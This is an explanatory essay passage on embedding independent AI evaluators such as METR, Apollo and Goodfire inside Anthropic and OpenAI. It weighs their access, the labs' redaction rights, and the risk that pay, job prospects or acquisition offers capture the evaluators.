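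The case for embedding external evaluators is that it gives them access during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo does this kind of evaluation and benefits if companies want more of it, but its point about timing is right. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

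Anthropic has adopted several of the protections described above. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers now have Anthropic laptops and desks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions in categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

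According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking METR's judgment against much of the evidence behind it, so readers would find it hard to notice if years among Anthropic's staff made the evaluators more lenient.

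In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) expects embedded evaluators to be captured. He argues that they would sit beside people with the same skills who earned perhaps five times as much, so many would eventually apply for jobs at the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron. He also points out that bank supervisors have power because the government requires their presence, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators.

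Karpf is right that pay could create an exchange without anyone making an offer. A legal requirement such as Amodei's November proposal would meet only part of his objection, because it could stop a company from sending its evaluators away but would not by itself make a job there less attractive. The bank regulator Kwak quotes as saying "No, I'm one of you" already worked for an official supervisor. METR's published disagreement with Anthropic counts somewhat against the prediction of capture, but it came within weeks of the new access, and capture would probably take longer.

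OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the terms fall short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, which gives them little time to adopt the company's outlook but also little time to learn how OpenAI works. OpenAI is not allowed to request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

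Another of the four, Goodfire, studies what happens inside AI models, and OpenAI's researchers will be the main readers of its findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than independent assessment. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator that hoped for such an offer would have reason to please the company, even if no one on its staff wanted a job there.

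OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period makes people wait before moving between the evaluator and the company, so a friendly report can't lead straight to a job. A longer wait would protect independence better, but it might discourage the people who understand the models best from becoming evaluators.
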